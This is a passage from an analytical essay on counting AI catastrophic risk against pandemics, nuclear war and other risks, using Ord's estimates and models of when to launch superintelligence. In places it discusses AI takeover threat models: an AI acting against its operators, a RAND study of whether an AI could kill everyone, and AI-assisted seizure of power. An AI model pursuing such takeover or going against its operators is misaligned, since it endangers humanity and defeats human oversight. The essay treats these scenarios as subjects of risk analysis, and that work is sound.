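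Double counting arises when different people estimate different entries. Suppose an AI researcher uses the second rule and reports 8 percent, while specialists in pandemics, war and politics use the first and also report 8 percent. Their figures add up to 16 percent because both include the three mixed cases. If each side had left those cases to the other, the figures would add up to 8 percent.

The second rule is also hard to apply when AI makes a catastrophe more likely without being necessary for it. If the risk from engineered pandemics is 1 percent without AI and 2 percent with it, AI adds one percentage point. But nobody could be sure whether a particular pandemic would have happened without AI. And if analysts apply the rule to every hazard, the war in the table counts twice, because it needed both nuclear weapons and an AI race.

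Anthropic combined the first two rules in its 2023 safety policy, which covered large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it". *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) objects that this leaves out indirect and contributing causes, as well as cases in which several models, each safe enough alone, are dangerous together. A war that resulted from an AI race would fail the test of direct causation, even if it would not have happened without AI.

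### What the published figures include

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the organisers asked for the probability that AI would "cause" human extinction. According to Hadshar, forecasters named bioweapons and nuclear weapons in their arguments as means an AI might use. The organisers also asked separately about nuclear weapons in the tournament and about engineered pathogens in a survey afterwards, so some forecasters may have counted the same scenario in two answers.

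The choice of counting rule could reverse the tournament's rankings. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.38 percent from AI and 0.09 percent from the other named sources. If about two fifths of the AI figure came from futures in which an AI uses pathogens or nuclear weapons, counting by final cause would put the other sources ahead. For a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters put the risk at 2.1 percent from AI and 5.9 percent from the other sources. If about half of the forecast nuclear risk came from wars that would not happen without AI, counting those wars as AI disasters would put AI ahead.

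Extinction by AI is hard to describe without including other risks on the list. In Scientific American, a scientist at the research organisation RAND describes how a team of three studied whether an AI trying to kill everyone could succeed. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and found that it would be very hard, though not impossible. If catastrophes were counted by their final cause, none of those extinctions would be attributed to AI.

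Ord's one-in-ten estimate for "unaligned artificial intelligence" raises the same problem. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird lists five kinds of AI catastrophe that it might or might not include:

- an AI that isn't trying to do what its operators want
- an AI that is trying, but makes a catastrophic mistake
- an AI that obeys its operators, who are malicious or hungry for power
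- an AI that follows the values humanity thinks it has, when its real values are different
- AI systems with no goals of their own that cause harm indirectly, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy.

Ord's chapter is mostly about the first kind. He also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future controlled by AI, but calls them "other threats". Aird sees three possible readings of the 10 percent: it covers all five kinds; it covers only some, because Ord considers the rest negligible; or it covers only some, and the rest are substantial but have no estimate. Aird doubts that Ord considers any of them negligible, since the same table has an entry for a risk of one in a billion.

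Under the third reading, Ord's total is too low. If the missing kinds of AI catastrophe carried a further 5 percent risk, a figure invented for illustration, the total would rise from 17.8 to about 22 percent. Aird tentatively thinks each of the first four kinds may contribute substantially.

Other parts of Ord's work suggest that he mostly counts by final cause. His "other" category includes dystopian scenarios, so a dictatorship that depends on AI may belong there. When he revisited his estimates in 2024, his discussion of pandemics included AI's help to bioterrorists. If half of the risk he assigns to engineered pandemics and the "other" category depended on AI, the second rule would move 2.7 percentage points to AI. The plain sums would then be 12.7 percent for AI and 6.3 percent for the rest, instead of 10 and 9.

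Grey and Segerie's classification of AI risks includes biological misuse, concentration of power and the permanent lock-in of values. Adding Ord's entries for other risks to an AI estimate based on that classification would count some pandemics and dictatorships twice.

### Does AI raise the other risks?

The counting rule matters more when the joint category is larger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes AI as a general-purpose capability that is entering biological research, cyber operations and nuclear decision-making, and changing how the risks in those fields interact.

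Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that AI models already make a biological attack more likely. Many safety assessments assume that a novice would lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by working in a laboratory. They think this assumption creates a false sense of security, and they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case is evidence that a determined person can sometimes do such work without expert training. But it involved chemistry, so we can't use it to estimate how much AI adds to the risk of a pandemic, let alone one that could end civilisation.

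AI also speeds up biology in general. Ord notes that researchers knew the structures of about 50,000 proteins when he wrote his book, and that DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted 200 million. He doesn't consider this a direct existential risk, but faster progress gives people less time to notice and prepare for new dangers.

The evidence on nuclear war consists mostly of arguments about how governments would behave. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways a race between the United States and China could lead to war. Military AI could leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A country might also attack if it feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The world's dependence on chips from Taiwan adds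 to the tension.

Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking the AI programme of a nuclear-armed country would be extremely dangerous. AI could also help keep the peace by monitoring arms control agreements or reducing human misjudgement. RAND researchers who studied how AI might start a major war concluded that it probably wouldn't do so directly, because nuclear deterrence and their usual caution would still restrain leaders.

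None of this work gives a probability for the joint category. It gives reason to take the category seriously, especially for engineered pandemics, but how much of each risk depends on AI is still a guess.

### AI as protection

AI could also lower the other risks. An aligned superintelligence, meaning an AI that shares people's goals and is far more capable than they are, might detect new diseases, help prevent wars and deflect asteroids. Building it later would leave humanity without that protection for longer but give researchers more time to make it safe.

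*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) weighs these effects using Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as the risk from asteroids, builds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a particular transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. By Ord's figures, the state risks (natural hazards, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage) add about 0.003 percent per year. Delaying superintelligence by a year would therefore prevent about 300 times as much risk as it added.

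But most of Ord's non-AI total comes from new technologies, which McAleese treats as step risks and puts at a total of about 8 percent. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could help humanity through those steps, whereas if it came last, humanity would have to survive them without its help and then face the risk from AI too. McAleese concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk if AI risk is large relative to the other risks, and to raise it if AI risk is relatively small.

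If, for example, superintelligence comes first, carries a 10 percent risk and removes the other dangers, the total risk is 10 percent. If the other technologies come first with their 8 percent risk, and AI still carries 10 percent, the total is 17.2 percent. The delay would have to cut AI risk from 10 to about 2.2 percent to keep the total at 10 percent.

The order in which technologies arrive doesn't have to depend on the speed of AI. McAleese prefers slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which would allow more time for AI safety without increasing the other risks. Delay could also backfire, because if computer chips kept getting cheaper in the meantime, more groups could build a superintelligence, including some with no safety team.

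### When does waiting stop paying?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a 2021 model by Binder that makes the condition for delay more exact. In the model, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety equals the hazard rate from everything else.

Write *h* for that hazard rate and *p* for the chance that a superintelligence launched now would cause a catastrophe. Suppose research removes a fraction *r* of the remaining AI risk each year. A year's wait lowers the chance of surviving until launch by a fraction *h*. It raises the chance of a safe launch from 1 − *p* to 1 − *p* + *rp*, a proportional gain of *rp*/(1 − *p*). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the loss, which means as long as

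*p*/(1 − *p*) > *h*/*r*.

This supports McAleese's conclusion that delay helps when AI risk is relatively large, but how quickly safety improves matters as much as the other risks. The table gives the AI risk below which waiting no longer helps. It uses Ord's non-AI total of 8.7 percent per century, or about 0.09 percent per year if the rate is constant, and assumes that a safe superintelligence would end the other risks.

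| Share of AI risk removed each year | Other risks at 0.09 percent per year | Other risks twice as high |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.9 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 1 percent | 8.3 percent | 15.4 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 48 percent | 65 percent |

If safety improves quickly, even a 2 percent AI risk is too high to accept now, because waiting a few years would lower it considerably. If safety hardly improves, waiting mostly prolongs exposure to other dangers. Nobody has measured the rate of improvement, *r*, and it could even be negative if AI companies cut corners to win a race.

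*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion about speed, but for technology as a whole. In its basic model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. If a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.1 percent per year and lasts a century, the total risk is 9.5 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts fifty years and the total risk falls to 4.9 percent. If progress stopped at that stage, catastrophe would eventually be certain.

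They add that richer societies can afford to spend more on safety, so the hazard rate may rise at first and later fall. But faster progress lowers the overall risk only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe, and the result applies when all technologies speed up together. It also doesn't apply to step risks, where inventing something carries the same risk whenever it happens, so inventing it sooner doesn't change the overall risk. An AI takeover soon after the first superintelligence would be a step risk, so the model gives little support for speeding up AI alone.

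Bostrom's 2026 calculations mostly favour launching superintelligence early, but they are based only on the interests of people alive today, nearly all of whom will die of ageing or disease if medicine doesn't improve. If superintelligence would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years, launching it would give them a longer expected lifespan than never building it, even with a 97 percent risk of killing everyone.

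This result differs so much from the earlier ones because it counts ordinary deaths as a harm of delay. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years implies a risk of death of about 2.5 percent per year, 27 times the rate from Ord's non-AI risks. If AI risk falls by 10 percent per year, the formula above then gives a launch threshold of about 20 percent risk instead of 0.9 percent. Bostrom leaves the calculation that includes future generations for later work. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström finds it abhorrent to argue for faster AI development in present circumstances.

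Economists have also modelled the trade-off between AI risk and prosperity. In a model by Charles Jones, explained in Houlden's *The AI Dilemma*, society chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a yearly risk of extinction. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner tolerates more risk if AI brings faster growth, and much less if people are more averse to risk. These models concern how much danger might be worth accepting for the benefits, so they don't help determine whether AI or the other risks are larger.

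### Twenty years or a century?

AI's effect on the other risks can change the comparison even if everyone agrees on the separate estimates. Ord's non-AI risks total 8.7 percent over the century, or 1.8 percent over the first twenty years at a constant rate. If a safe superintelligence arrived then and removed them, their total for the century would be 1.8 percent. If AI doubled them for the whole century, the total would be 16.6 percent.

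The table assumes that superintelligence arrives after twenty years and carries a 10 percent risk of its own at that point.

| Effect of AI on the other risks | Other risks over the century | Total, including AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 percent | 17.8 percent |
| Removes them after 20 years | 1.8 percent | 11.6 percent |
| Doubles them for 20 years, then removes them | 3.6 percent | 13.2 percent |
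| Doubles them after 20 years | 15.1 percent | 23.6 percent |
| Doubles them for the whole century | 16.6 percent | 25.0 percent |

AI's own risk is 10 percent in every row, but it ranges from more than five times the other risks combined to less than two thirds of their total. The third row may be more realistic than the second, because AI could make pathogens easier to design well before it could reliably stop a pandemic.

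Protection may also come too late for some dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that people could use AI to seize a country before AI could take over by itself, since a takeover would be easier for an AI with the help of people who already had power. A later superintelligence might then protect the dictatorship instead of helping to remove it, because the dictators would control the AI.

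### Matching the comparison to the question

The counting rule doesn't affect the total danger this century as long as it counts each catastrophe once. The estimates should describe the world we expect, including AI's effects on pandemics, war and politics. A joint category helps expose the cases that two specialists might both include or both leave out.

To find how much risk AI adds, we need to compare that total with the risk in a world without advanced AI. If the risk without AI is 8.7 percent, AI adds 2.9 percentage points when it removes the other risks after twenty years and 16.3 points when it doubles them throughout. In the first case, AI would lower the century's total risk if its own risk were below about 7 percent. Over three centuries, the total risk would reach 24 percent without AI but stay at 11.6 percent with AI that removes the other risks after twenty years.

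Ord's 8.7 percent is only a stand-in for the risk without AI, because he was estimating risks in the real world, where he expects AI to advance. His figures may include ways that AI would raise or lower the other risks. As an extreme case, if he expected AI to end all the other risks after twenty years, the whole 8.7 percent would fall within those years. At the same yearly rate, a century without AI would carry a risk of 37 percent. To estimate the risk without AI directly, forecasters would have to assess the other risks on the assumption that nobody builds advanced AI.

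A decision about delay should be based on how much each risk would change during the delay, rather than on either century total. If a superintelligence ready today carried a 10 percent risk and would end the other dangers, waiting ten years would lower the total risk only if AI risk fell below about 9.2 percent by then. If the other risks were twice as high, AI risk would have to fall below about 8.3 percent.
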